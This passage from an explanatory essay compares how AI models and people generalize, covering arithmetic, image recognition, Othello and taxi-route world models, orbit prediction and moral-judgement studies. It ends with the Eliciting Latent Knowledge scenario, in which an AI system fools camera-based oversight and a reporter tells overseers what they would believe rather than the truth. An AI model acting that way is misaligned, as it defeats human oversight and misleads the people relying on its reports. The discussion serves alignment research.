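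The working influenced the answers. Dalton took ten problems on which the earliest of the three versions had written working that led to a wrong answer, and gave that working to the earliest and final versions. Both could solve these problems without any working, but with it the earliest version repeated the wrong answer on all ten and the final version on seven. In another test, Dalton prevented the final version from using parts of its own working. Blocking only the statement that applied a carry did little more damage than blocking a random statement. Also blocking the previous statement, where the model had worked out the carry, did more damage than blocking a random pair, which suggests that the model can recover a carry from either statement.

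The carries inside the network were harder to identify. At the end of the question, probes read the incoming carry correctly 71% to 74% of the time, compared with 57% for always choosing the more common value. Dalton then tried to change the carry by swapping activations between pairs of sums, chosen so that a different carry should alter exactly one digit of the answer. One method produced the predicted answer in 12.5% of 64 tests on the final version and 1.6% on the earliest, and another never produced it.

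The model may have no separate internal carry like the one in the school method, or it may spread the carry over more positions and layers than these interventions changed. The successful intervention on Gemma-2-9B was tested less strictly, because it counted as a success if it changed the probability of one digit, even if the rest of the answer became wrong.

### What happens when a model stops writing the steps

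Writing out steps takes time, so developers may want to train a model to give the same answers without them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) examined whether a network trained this way keeps the procedure it had followed in writing. In one task, the network had to keep a running total by modular addition, as on a clock, and report it after up to 25 steps.

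Small transformers trained only on the final totals failed to learn the task. Those trained on every intermediate total succeeded, and did almost as well on test inputs from a different distribution. The researchers then kept training the network while removing the intermediate totals from the examples one at a time, until it had to give the final total immediately.

Many of these networks scored above 95% on the usual inputs, but far fewer did so on unusual ones. In two runs that the researchers followed in detail, accuracy on the unusual inputs fell as they removed more of the written steps. Most of the networks had only four layers, and some succeeded on the usual inputs with one, so they could not have carried out 25 steps one after another. They must have combined many inputs at once, and this method often matched the written procedure only on the usual inputs.

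This loss is not inevitable. Tsilivis and colleagues studied a related task, deciding whether a hidden group of inputs contains an odd or even number of ones. They prove that a simplified one-layer network can learn to skip the written steps and still give the right answer to every input. However, they fix in advance the part of that network that distinguishes odd from even, while their ordinary networks had to learn the corresponding operation. The experiments also used small networks and did not test multi-digit addition, so we cannot tell from them how much accuracy a large model would lose. They do give developers a reason to test a model both with and without written working, because good results with it may not carry over to immediate answers.

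### Calculators and code

For plain sums, a developer can avoid most of these problems by letting the model run a program. When Bie and colleagues tested Gemini 2.5 Pro with this ability, it usually added the numbers with a short Python script. It was the only system they tested whose accuracy did not drop substantially as the numbers grew. It erred only when it did not use the script or miscopied the result.

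People use calculators for long sums and accept the results, so they would endorse the answer of a model that uses one correctly, however the model itself adds. The model still has to recognize when a problem needs the tool and enter the right numbers. Bie and colleagues doubt that developers can make general-purpose systems reliable by correcting one weakness at a time, because developers cannot fully anticipate the others. Many other weaknesses will also be harder to fix than addition, because people already had a program that correctly adds numbers of any practical length.

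## Image recognition, board games and route finding from many partial cues

Researchers can see exactly where a model's addition departs from the column method, but nobody can write down a comparable method for recognizing a cat in a photograph. They instead compare people and networks on pictures chosen to reveal what each relies on. Board games and street maps have simple rules, but the networks in the experiments below received only records of moves. In all these tasks, a network can reach the right answer by combining many partial cues, as language models do with their bag of heuristics for arithmetic.

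### Recognizing objects from small patches

Brendel and Bethge (2019), in *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet*, built an image classifier that cannot use the arrangement of an object's parts. Their network, BagNet, is a variant of ResNet-50. It processes each small square patch of a picture separately and scores how strongly that patch supports each possible label. It then averages the scores:

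S(label) = [s_1(label) + s_2(label) + … + s_n(label)] / n

Here s_i(label) is the evidence from patch i, and n is the number of patches. The network outputs the label with the highest average.

An average is the same in any order, so the positions of the patches make no difference. Brendel and Bethge point out that a picture of five loose wheels would give such a network more evidence for "bicycle" than an ordinary photograph of a bicycle, because the network ignores whether there is also a frame and a saddle.

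BagNet still did well on ImageNet, whose photographs fall into 1,000 categories. With patches 33 pixels wide, about 2% of the picture's area, its five highest-scoring labels included the right one for 87.6% of photographs. With patches 17 pixels wide, about 0.6% of the area, the figure was 80.5%, level with AlexNet, a well-known network from 2012.

Some of BagNet's cues had little to do with the object. Photographs of the tench, a large fish, usually show someone holding one up, and BagNet often identified the fish from fingers against a greenish background. It also labelled a photograph of a cleaver as a Granny Smith apple because of pieces of cucumber in the picture. VGG-16, an ordinary image network, also misclassified that photograph.

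BagNet's score shows that a network can classify most ImageNet photographs without using the arrangement of their parts, but other networks might still use it. Brendel and Bethge therefore scrambled photographs into textures that keep the small details but lose the overall shape. People found these much harder to recognize, whereas VGG-16's accuracy fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%.

Another test measured the effect of hiding several parts of a picture, first separately and then together. In BagNet, the effects of hiding well-separated parts add up. If hiding one wheel lowers the score for "bicycle" by 2 points and hiding the other lowers it by 3, hiding both lowers it by 5. VGG-16 behaved in much the same way when the parts were more than about 30 pixels apart. In deeper and more accurate networks, the combined effect differed more from the sum of the separate effects, which suggests that these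 networks made more use of how the parts fit together.

### Texture and shape

A small patch of an animal's coat shows the texture but not the animal's outline, so a network that relies on patches should be sensitive to texture. In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues tested this with cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A network's shape bias is the share of its answers that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) reports that 70–80% of answers from standard networks such as ResNet-50 follow the texture. People usually choose the shape, and even children aged four to six do so 88% of the time on average.

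The figure for children comes from *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025), which also reports that a ResNet-50 came close to human shape bias when trained on images altered to imitate the way children's vision develops. Its shape bias was stronger than that of every other model in the comparison, including large models trained on both pictures and text. The network's design was standard, so its earlier preference for texture must have come largely from its training. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports that image networks shifted towards shape when language guided their training, though on a small dataset.

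These scores are an imperfect measure of how a network processes shapes. *Visual Anagrams* reports that removing the texture from the background of cue-conflict images raised networks' shape-bias scores, even though the shapes and the networks stayed the same. People also find the textures in these images hard to identify. In *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), people's agreement was only 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. People may therefore prefer shape on this test partly because they could not identify some of the textures.

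*Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) reports that leading models still recognised shapes much less accurately than people, especially abstract shapes that did not belong to a familiar category. People were nearly perfect on both kinds. The models apparently relied on knowing what kind of object a shape represented, which would help with a cat's outline but not with an arbitrary blob.

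### Whether people and networks make the same mistakes

The raw rate of agreement between two observers can be misleading. *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (2021) points out that two observers who are each right 95% of the time will agree on at least 90% of images even if they never make the same mistake. To correct for agreement by chance, *Beyond accuracy* (Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann, 2020) proposed a measure called error consistency.

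Let c_obs be the share of images on which the two observers are both right or both wrong, and let p_1 and p_2 be their accuracies. If their mistakes were independent, the expected share would be

c_exp = p_1 × p_2 + (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2)

Error consistency, written κ (kappa), is the agreement beyond chance as a fraction of the most there could be:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Suppose a person and a network each get 10 images wrong out of 100. Then c_exp = 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82, and κ depends on how many of the mistakes they share.

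| Shared mistakes | Both right | Both wrong | c_obs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80 | 0 | 0.80 | −0.11 |
| 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.82 | 0 |
| 4 | 84 | 4 | 0.88 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 90 | 10 | 1.00 | 1 |

Geirhos and colleagues compared ten people with 16 networks on 1,280 cue-conflict images. Pairs of people averaged a κ of 0.331, which corresponds to about four shared mistakes in the example. ResNet-50 paired with a person averaged only 0.068. AlexNet, an older and less accurate network, averaged slightly more with a person, at 0.080. The networks agreed with one another more than people did, even when their designs were quite different.

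More accurate networks made more human-like mistakes on black silhouettes, but not on line drawings or cue-conflict images. Even a high κ would not have proved that a network used the human method, since different algorithms can give the same output for every input. Two observers also count as agreeing under this measure if they are both wrong, even if one answers "dog" and the other "chair".

Newer models have come closer to people. On a set of difficult images designed for models trained on web data, *LAION-C* (2025) reports a κ of 0.15 to 0.45 between people and models, but still describes the behavioural differences as large. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested models on a different task, grouping the elements of a picture into wholes. The strongest models scored between 0.54 and 0.59 against the average of ten people. Pairs of people averaged 0.489, and the person who agreed best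 with the rest of the group scored 0.616. On that task, the strongest models were therefore about as good as the most typical people at predicting which items people would get wrong.

These figures come from different images and tasks, so they do not form a single trend, but they do show that large networks sometimes make humanlike mistakes. The human baseline also varies widely, with κ for pairs of people in the grouping task ranging from 0.150 to 0.812.

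### Pictures that are equivalent to a network but not to people

Error consistency depends on which pictures researchers test. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) created pictures specifically to expose differences between people and a particular network. They recorded the network's activations at one layer for a natural image, then adjusted the pixels of an artificial image until it produced nearly the same activations. The two images are called metamers for that network because they are physically different but equivalent to it from that layer onwards. If the network ignored only the differences that people ignore, people would recognize the artificial image too.

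*Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes the results. People had to sort the artificial images into 16 categories, so guessing would be right about 6% of the time. They could still recognize some of the images made to match early layers. Those made to match deep layers looked like noise, and people's accuracy on them was close to chance. Feather and colleagues found the same pattern with spoken words when they made metamers for two speech recognition networks. Several changes to training made the images easier to recognize, but none closed the gap between people and the networks. The most effective was adversarial training, in which a network is trained on images altered to mislead it.

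Much of the difference appears to be specific to each network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) cites the finding that people tend to recognize a network's metamers when other networks also do. The paper confirmed that metamers for the deep layers of a single network remain unrecognizable. But images made to match several networks at once could look natural, because they had to keep the features that all those networks used.

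Such images are extremely unlikely to turn up by accident, so they add almost nothing to the rate of disagreement in ordinary use. They matter more if a person or a program searches for inputs that a network will label in a particular way, because that search can find pictures that the disagreement bound does not cover.

### Rats and people

Animals and people can also learn the same task in different ways. In *A computationally informed comparison between the strategies of rodents and humans*, Schnell, Leemans and colleagues (2023) used a neural network to help design a task in which rats and people learned to tell the same objects apart. The image pairs that were hard for rats were mostly not the ones that were hard for people, which suggests that the two species relied on different strategies.

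Other experiments suggest what rats might use. *The importance of contrast features in rat vision* reports that rats combine several contrast cues, such as whether one part of a picture is brighter than another. It also describes an earlier study, which inferred roughly this rule: if the bottom of the screen is grey, check the top middle and avoid the brighter of the two pictures.

Rats and people are biologically much closer to each other than either is to a transformer, and both learned this task from examples, yet they solved it differently. Success on the same task is therefore weak evidence that two learners use the same method, whether they are machines or animals. The result also counts against assuming that any capable visual system would find the human strategy.

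### How Othello-GPT keeps track of the board

Othello-GPT, which Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a transformer with 25 million parameters that predicts moves in Othello. In this game, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. A legal move traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. The network was trained on lists of squares from games of random legal moves, and it never received the rules or a picture of the board. Even so, *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) reports that over 99% of the moves it predicts are legal.

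The network appears to first update an internal record of the board, which researchers can read from its activations, and then use that record to work out which moves are legal. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats this as an example of a network learning a hidden model of the game.

The way the network updates its record is less like a person following the rules. According to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues found that the network's computations amount to a bag of heuristics. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons* uses decision trees (short series of yes/no questions about the state of the game) to describe what individual neurons respond to.

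A person can apply one rule anywhere on the board by following the line of discs outwards from the new one in each of the eight directions. A local rule covers far less, for example "if Black has just played the first square of row three, the second square is white and the third is black, then the second square is now black". Enough of these rules will give the right board nearly every time. But if the network has to learn them separately, it may have weak rules, or none, for arrangements that were rare in training.

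Vafa and colleagues tested whether training on Othello makes a network generalize by board position. They trained networks further on small datasets that gave each board position a random label of 0 or 1. A network that generalizes by position should give the same label to any two games that lead to the same position. On a scale from 0 (no better than an uninformative model) to 1, a transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.703 and one trained on the new task from scratch scored 0.708, so training on Othello had not made the network any more likely to generalize this way.

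One explanation comes from the same study, in which researchers trained networks to reconstruct the whole board. The reconstructions often had wrong squares but allowed exactly the same legal moves as the true board. Predicting legal moves requires only enough information about the board to determine those moves. That may not be enough to answer a new question, such as which player has more discs along the edge.

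### Taxi routes with forced detours

A high rate of legal moves can be weak evidence that a network tracks the state of a game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into any of seven columns that still has room, until the board is full. If the board has 1,000 rows, a model that picks columns at random and keeps no record of earlier moves will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

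For a more realistic test, they trained transformers on routes between points in Manhattan, whose street network has 4,580 intersections. Each training example gave a starting point, a destination and a series of directions such as north or south-east. One model learned from shortest routes and another from random walks to the destination. Nearly 100% of the next turns each model predicted were legal. The shortest-route model also found the shortest route for 97% of new pairs of points.

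The researchers then checked whether the models kept a consistent record of position. Two routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination should allow the same continuations. The random-walk model failed this test about half the time, and the shortest-route model about 90% of the time. The map the researchers drew from the random-walk model's routes had streets that ran in impossible directions and crossed over others. Adding random errors to correct routes at the same rate gave a map much closer to the real one.

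The researchers tested the models with detours, sometimes replacing a model's chosen turn with the legal turn it rated lowest, but always leaving a possible route to the destination. With no detours, 99% of the shortest-route model's trips were valid. This fell to 66% with a 1% chance of a detour at each turn, and to 6% with a 10% chance. The random-walk model was much more robust, and still completed about half of its trips when the researchers replaced three-quarters of its turns.

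The training data had a similar effect in Othello. A network trained on artificial games played almost perfectly after forced moves, but one trained on championship games failed immediately. Expert players and shortest routes avoid many legal positions, so training on them gives a network few examples of how to recover from an unusual move. A driver who knows the streets, by contrast, can plan a new route even from a corner where she has never been forced to turn.

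### A good map that the model sometimes misreads

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, argue that the random-walk model has a good internal map of Manhattan but sometimes misidentifies its position on it. They found a direction in the model's activations for each intersection, and could use these directions to identify the current intersection with at least 90% accuracy for 99.6% of intersections. They also changed the model's internal position to a different intersection one move from the destination. In 93% of 200 tests, the model then chose the correct turn for the new position, compared with 8% when they inserted a random intersection.

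The model stores thousands of intersections in a limited number of dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap. If the signal for the true position is weak, noise can activate the wrong intersection, and the model may choose a turn that is legal there but not where the taxi is. Many of these errors are harmless, because intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar directions. The turn is then legal at both places, and the model can recover by using its record of recent positions.

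These errors are most serious when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 moves from its destination. Such situations make up 0.1% of the training distribution but 5.4% of the test used to reconstruct the map. They are therefore 54 times as common in the test, so W in the disagreement bound is at least 54.

This account supports a more hopeful view of the random-walk model, because its representation of the streets is mostly sound and some of its failures can be fixed. When Beckmann and colleagues kept strengthening the signal for the correct position, the success rate in their own detour test rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, but more than a quarter of the trips still failed. The account does not support such a view of the shortest-route model. By the same measure, Beckmann and colleagues could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections in that model, and it completed none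 of its trips in the detour test.

### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Vafa and colleagues' 2025 study also asked whether a transformer that predicts the movements of planets has learned the law of gravity. They trained it on 10 million simulated solar systems, and its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. The researchers then trained it further to predict the gravitational force on each planet. Newton's law gives the size of that force as

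F = G × m_1 × m_2 / r²

where m_1 and m_2 are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant.

The researchers used a program to search for a formula that fit the model's answers. It found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. None resembled Newton's law, and one made the force depend only on the cosine of a cosine of a mass. When the researchers gave another model the true masses, positions and velocities, the program recovered the correct law from that model's predictions.

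The strange formulas describe how the model extended what it had learned to a new task. They may not be the formulas it used to predict orbits. Kepler could predict planets' positions by fitting ellipses to their paths, decades before Newton explained the ellipses with a force. A network could also predict orbits without using a force.

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found evidence that transformers do learn Kepler's method under some conditions. They first identified a problem in the original design, which divided each coordinate into 7,000 separate symbols. The network started with no information about which symbols stood for neighbouring positions, and it learned only a rough map of space. They gave their own networks continuous coordinates instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up.

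The method these networks learned depended on how much of the past they could use. With the last 100 positions, a network's activations encoded the dimensions of the ellipse almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.998, where 1 is a perfect fit) but the force less exactly (R² ≈ 0.9). With only the last two positions, they encoded the force almost perfectly (R² ≈ 0.999) and the ellipse less exactly. Two positions are enough for Newton's method because together they give the planet's speed and direction.

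The networks given the longer history made more accurate predictions, since an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise. A developer who compared the networks' accuracy on ordinary orbits would therefore choose one that fits ellipses. If a passing star then pulled the planet off course, that network might keep predicting the old ellipse, whereas a network that calculated forces could in principle adjust. Liu and colleagues expect the force-based method to generalize better to unfamiliar situations, but they present this as speculation. They tested only simulated orbits around a single fixed sun.

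## Models that reproduce human moral judgements

Moral judgement is the area closest to human values where researchers can directly compare a model's outputs with people's. They describe an act, ask people and a language model to rate how right or wrong it is, and compare the ratings. The ratings often match very closely. But a model might match human ratings of familiar descriptions by recognizing their wording, much as BERT relied on shared words, and then rate a new description differently from people.

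*Can AI language models replace human participants?* (Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) compared moral ratings from GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with people's ratings of 464 short scenarios from five published papers. The scenarios ranged from yelling at a server to saving someone from being hit by a car. GPT-3.5 rated each one after reading a few examples, and its ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 is a perfect linear match. In one of the five datasets, the correlation was also above 0.93 for men, women, younger people and older people separately.

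Dillion and colleagues had doubted that a language model could reproduce human moral judgements. They suggested that moral judgement might be easier than it seems because much of it depends on a few features that a model can probably detect in text, such as whether someone acted intentionally and whether the victim was vulnerable. GPT-3.5 matched people's judgements less well when intuitions conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but the model did not, and it judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

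### New meanings in nearly the same words

Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, took 30 of these scenarios and changed a few words in each, or sometimes a single letter, so that the meaning changed. They had 374 Americans rate either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions. These are the average ratings for three of the pairs:

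| Original act | Reworded act | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting off a local elder's beard to shame him | …to shave him | −2.94 → 0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | …rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 → −1.35 | 3.86 → 3.81 |
| Setting traps to kill stray cats | …to kill rats | −2.78 → 1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |

Across all 30 pairs, people's average rating moved by 2.20 points. GPT-4o-mini's moved by 0.42, GPT-3.5's by 0.75 and Llama 3.1's by 1.18. The fourth model, CENTAUR, is a version of Llama trained further on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, and its ratings moved by 1.25. People's average crossed the neutral point in eight pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's did not cross it in any.

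In the original scenarios, wording matches meaning closely enough that a system that has learned which phrases usually describe bad behaviour will give the same ratings as one that understands what happened. When "shame" becomes "shave", nearly all the words stay the same but the act is different, so the first system repeats its old rating and the second changes it. A model might also repeat its rating because it took "shave" for a misprint, but the instructions said that strange wording was not an error.

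Schröder and colleagues argue that training on text leads a model to treat similarly worded sentences alike, even when their meanings differ. GPT-4o-mini's ratings fit that account well. Llama's and CENTAUR's ratings shifted more than half as much as people's did, though often on different scenarios, so both models must have been responding to some of the changes in meaning. People may overlook small changes in wording too. On average, they approved of helping a man in a wheelchair "into a busy intersection" (1.76), perhaps because many read it as helping him across.

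### What a correlation over averages can hide

The usual measure of agreement in these studies is Pearson's correlation. If x_i is the average human rating of scenario i, y_i is the model's rating, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages of each over all scenarios, then

r = Σ(x_i − x̄)(y_i − ȳ) / √[Σ(x_i − x̄)² × Σ(y_i − ȳ)²]

Doubling every y_i, or adding a point to each, leaves the correlation r unchanged. A model that judged every act twice as harshly or as favourably as people do would still score 1. Something like this happens in practice. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that Matthew Grizzard and colleagues compared two OpenAI models' ratings of 60 situations with those of 940 people. The correlations were high, but the models' ratings differed clearly from people's in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good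 acts as better than people did, and bad acts as worse.

The choice of scenarios can also make a high correlation easy to achieve. On average, people rated 16 of Schröder's 30 original acts at 2.4 or higher and the other 14 at about −2 or lower. A rater who gave 4 to every good act and −4 to every bad one would have a correlation of 0.99 with the human averages. GPT-4o-mini also scored 0.99, and GPT-3.5 scored 0.97. A near-perfect correlation on these 30 scenarios therefore requires only telling good acts from bad ones. The full set of 464 scenarios also varied in severity, so it was probably a harder test.

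After the rewording, GPT-4o-mini's correlation with people fell to 0.53. A person's correlation with the average would also fall, because people disagreed more about the reworded acts and their average ratings were closer together. If we assume that a single participant's departures from the average on different scenarios are unrelated, the published averages and standard deviations imply that her correlation with the average would be roughly 0.87 on the original scenarios and 0.49 on the reworded ones. By this measure, GPT-4o-mini looks slightly more typical than a single participant on both sets. Much stronger evidence against the model is that its ratings of the reworded acts had a correlation of 0.98 with people's ratings of the originals, as if it were still rating the old sentences.

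An average rating may also represent few of the participants. Ratings of the campaign to release rightfully convicted prisoners had a standard deviation of 2.93, higher than the 2.58 expected if everyone had picked a whole number from the scale at random. A model that gave the average rating of −1.35 would disagree with many participants. In cases like this, whether a model generalizes as people do is not well defined until someone specifies whose judgement it should match.

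### The same verdict with different motives

Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, looked beyond overall moral verdicts to judgements of character and motive. In their scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatment he never gave, and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Five models and 867 people in two groups rated the doctor's character and motives on six-point scales.

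In the smaller group's version of the scenario, the models' character ratings correlated with people's at 0.90 to 0.95. But each correlation covered only four averages, one for each thing the doctor might do. The smallest model, Llama-3.1-8B, had a correlation of 0.92 even though it rated the doctor who stayed silent and the one who went to the newspaper almost identically, at 4.09 and 4.08.

The models' ratings of the doctor's motives differed more from people's. People rated the doctor's desire to help others about the same whether she reported the fraud or stayed silent (a change of −0.01 points), but they rated her as more hostile towards the colleague when she reported it (+0.66). Every model rated her desire to help higher when she reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points, while the models' hostility ratings showed no consistent change. People who saw more hostility also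 tended to judge the doctor's character less favourably, and this link was weaker in four of the five models.

These motive ratings are outputs too, so they don't show how a model reached its verdict. But they do suggest where people and models might disagree. If a doctor reported the fraud purely out of spite, people might think much less of her while a model still approved. Wu and Dreher did not test this case.

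### Yes, no and doing nothing

A model can also fail in the opposite way to GPT-4o-mini, by changing its answer when only the wording changes. The first study in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared several models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 realistic moral dilemmas. Where a moral rule conflicted with the better overall outcome, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and did so more often than people. This preference for inaction is called omission bias.

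A second study found the same bias, and also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no" however the question was phrased. Cheung and colleagues did not find this tendency in people. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* gives an example in which you are on an important call and your roommate has a serious problem. The question can be phrased as whether you leave the call to help or whether you stay on it rather than help. Answering "no" means staying in the first case and leaving in the second.

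To measure omission bias properly, researchers have to ask both whether to act and whether to refrain. If every question asked whether to act, a model that always said "no" would seem to prefer inaction. If half the questions asked whether to refrain, the same model would choose to act half the time.

PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the models also showed both biases in more everyday dilemmas, while the human participants did not. Many people prefer inaction to some degree and might accept a model's advice to do nothing. But hardly anyone who saw the two roommate questions side by side would endorse answering "no" to both, so those answers fail even the looser standard of human endorsement.

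Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' moral answers were highly sensitive to changes as simple as relabelling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)".

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) repeated this kind of test on ten newer Claude, GPT and Gemini models, with 1.35 million trials on twenty dilemmas. The experiments separately varied the phrasing of the question, the order of the answers and their labels. The largest yes-no biases came almost entirely from the answer word and its position. Several of the newest models seemed consistent when the question was reversed, but this hid a separate bias towards one kind of verdict. Asking a model to reason first changed the biases without removing them.

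Huang also had the models answer in free text, and a second model recorded their decisions. These decisions agreed fairly well with a separate graded measure of each model's position (median correlation 0.87). The models therefore seem to have reasonably stable moral positions that the yes/no format distorts, and some of the bias in earlier studies may come from that format.

### Whether better models or more human data would close the gap

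In *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) replied to Schröder and colleagues. They objected that many of the reworded scenarios, such as rescuing a tree from an injured kitten or closing an elevator door before an elderly mosquito could get in, made little sense. They wrote 72 new scenarios by changing morally important features of older ones, such as the harm done or the person's intentions, then collected ratings from 727 Americans and four models, including GPT-5. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.98 on the old scenarios and 0.89 to 0.95 on the new ones, and their average error was not significantly larger on the new ones.

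The researchers also had people rate how confusing each scenario was. Schröder's reworded scenarios were the most confusing, and people disagreed about them most. The models' error on them was 1.08 points larger than on the originals. Adjusting for confusion reduced this gap to 0.63 points, and adjusting for disagreement as well reduced it to 0.44, which was no longer statistically significant.

This weakens the case against the models but does not refute it. With only 30 pairs, the remaining gap could be from −0.21 to 1.08 points, so it may be zero or as large as before. Dillion and colleagues acknowledge that adjusting for disagreement may also remove real failures on difficult cases. The scenarios about killing rats and releasing rightfully convicted prisoners are also not confusing.

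The two groups also tested different things. Schröder's pairs changed the meaning while keeping the text as similar as possible. The newer scenarios changed the wording along with features such as harm and intention. The 2023 paper had suggested that models detect such features easily, so a model that relied on them could do well on the newer scenarios but badly on Schröder's pairs.

Of the four models, GPT-5 correlated most strongly with human judgements, at 0.97, but its mean squared error was 1.00, compared with 0.57 for the much smaller Qwen-3-32B. GPT-5 was therefore typically off by about one point. Chance variation in who took part cannot explain an error that large, because the averages from two random halves of the human sample differed by only 0.23 points.

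Nobody has settled how much the original result owed to training data. The 464 scenarios came from published papers, and GPT-3.5 may have read them or many sentences like them. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway*, the researchers checked for this by comparing how the model completed a scenario from its opening words. This can detect memorized text, but not whether the model had read similar sentences and people's opinions of them. Dillion and colleagues also used a survey of family values in 32 countries that appeared after the training cutoffs of the models they tested on it. The correlations with each country's average answers were 0.60 for GPT-4.1 and 0.50 for Llama 3.3. The unfamiliar data may explain these lower figures, but so may the harder task of predicting differences between countries.

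More human data made little difference in Schröder's experiment. CENTAUR had trained on millions of human responses, yet its ratings moved only 0.07 points further than those of the Llama model it was built from. Drawing more answers from one model does not help much either. Dillion and colleagues asked the same question 500 times and found that the spread of answers poorly predicted how much people disagree. Models generally estimated disagreement better when asked directly what share of people would choose each rating. They may therefore contain more information about human disagreement than their own ratings show, although whether it affects their behaviour depends on the goals they have learned.

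The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models behave more like people. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that inducing an emotion could reverse up to 20% of models' moral verdicts, and that more capable models were less susceptible. But a model whose verdicts never changed with context would not be humanlike. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed details known to influence people, such as whether the hostages in a story were the reader's own family. Nearly all of the 22 models became more willing to break a moral rule, as people did. But people responded most to personal relationships and least to explicit benefits, while most models responded most to explicit benefits.

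A model's agreement with people on the original dilemmas poorly predicted whether its judgements shifted where people's did. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the dilemmas, but the rank correlations between its shifts and human shifts were only 0.28 to 0.50. OpenHermes, a small open model, agreed on 35%, but its shifts were closer to people's than GPT-4o-mini's were for two of the three kinds of change. These correlations are imprecise because the human survey covered only 20 dilemmas. Across the full set of dilemmas, newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic responded less to context than their predecessors, while newer open models such as Llama and DeepSeek responded more.

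## Different learned goals behind the same good behaviour

A model's moral ratings show how it judges acts described to it, but they are much weaker evidence of what it will pursue when it chooses the acts itself. A system's goal is the outcome its choices tend to bring about across many situations, and developers have to infer it from how the system behaves. Good behaviour in training can fit several goals, just as a list of correct sums fits both plus and quus.

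### Two reporters for a diamond in a vault

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, imagine an AI system that protects a diamond in a building full of sensors and machinery. Its predictor takes the view from a camera and a possible series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the system searches for actions whose videos they would judge favourably. Some series of actions are too complicated for people to follow. One of these might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera, and the video would still look perfect.

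The predictor must represent the tampering in some form, or it could not predict what the camera will show afterwards. The researchers therefore consider training a second component, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions about what is happening. People can supply reliable answers only for situations they understand, so the reporter has to be trained on those, in the hope that it will also answer honestly about situations they don't.

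Two very different reporters would do equally well in training. The direct translator converts the predictor's information into human terms. If the predictor records what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and reports whether that is in the vault, in a robber's bag or in another country. The human simulator works out what a person would believe after watching the video, and gives that as its answer. Asked whether the diamond is still there, they would answer as follows:

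| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays on its pedestal | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A robber takes it in full view | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A robber takes it and makes the camera show an old picture | The diamond | No | Yes |

If training contains only cases like the top two, both reporters fit the training data perfectly. Christiano and colleagues say it is not obvious which one training would produce. They were looking for methods that work even in the worst case, so their argument shows that this method could produce the simulator but does not estimate how likely that is.

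Mistakes by the people who label the videos favour the simulator, because it reproduces them. With the 1% error rate assumed earlier for the word lists, each "yes" from someone the robber fooled multiplies a Bayesian learner's odds for the simulator by 99, and five such labels multiply them by about 9.5 billion. To move the odds back, developers need labels from people who know more than the video shows, such as someone who has opened the vault.

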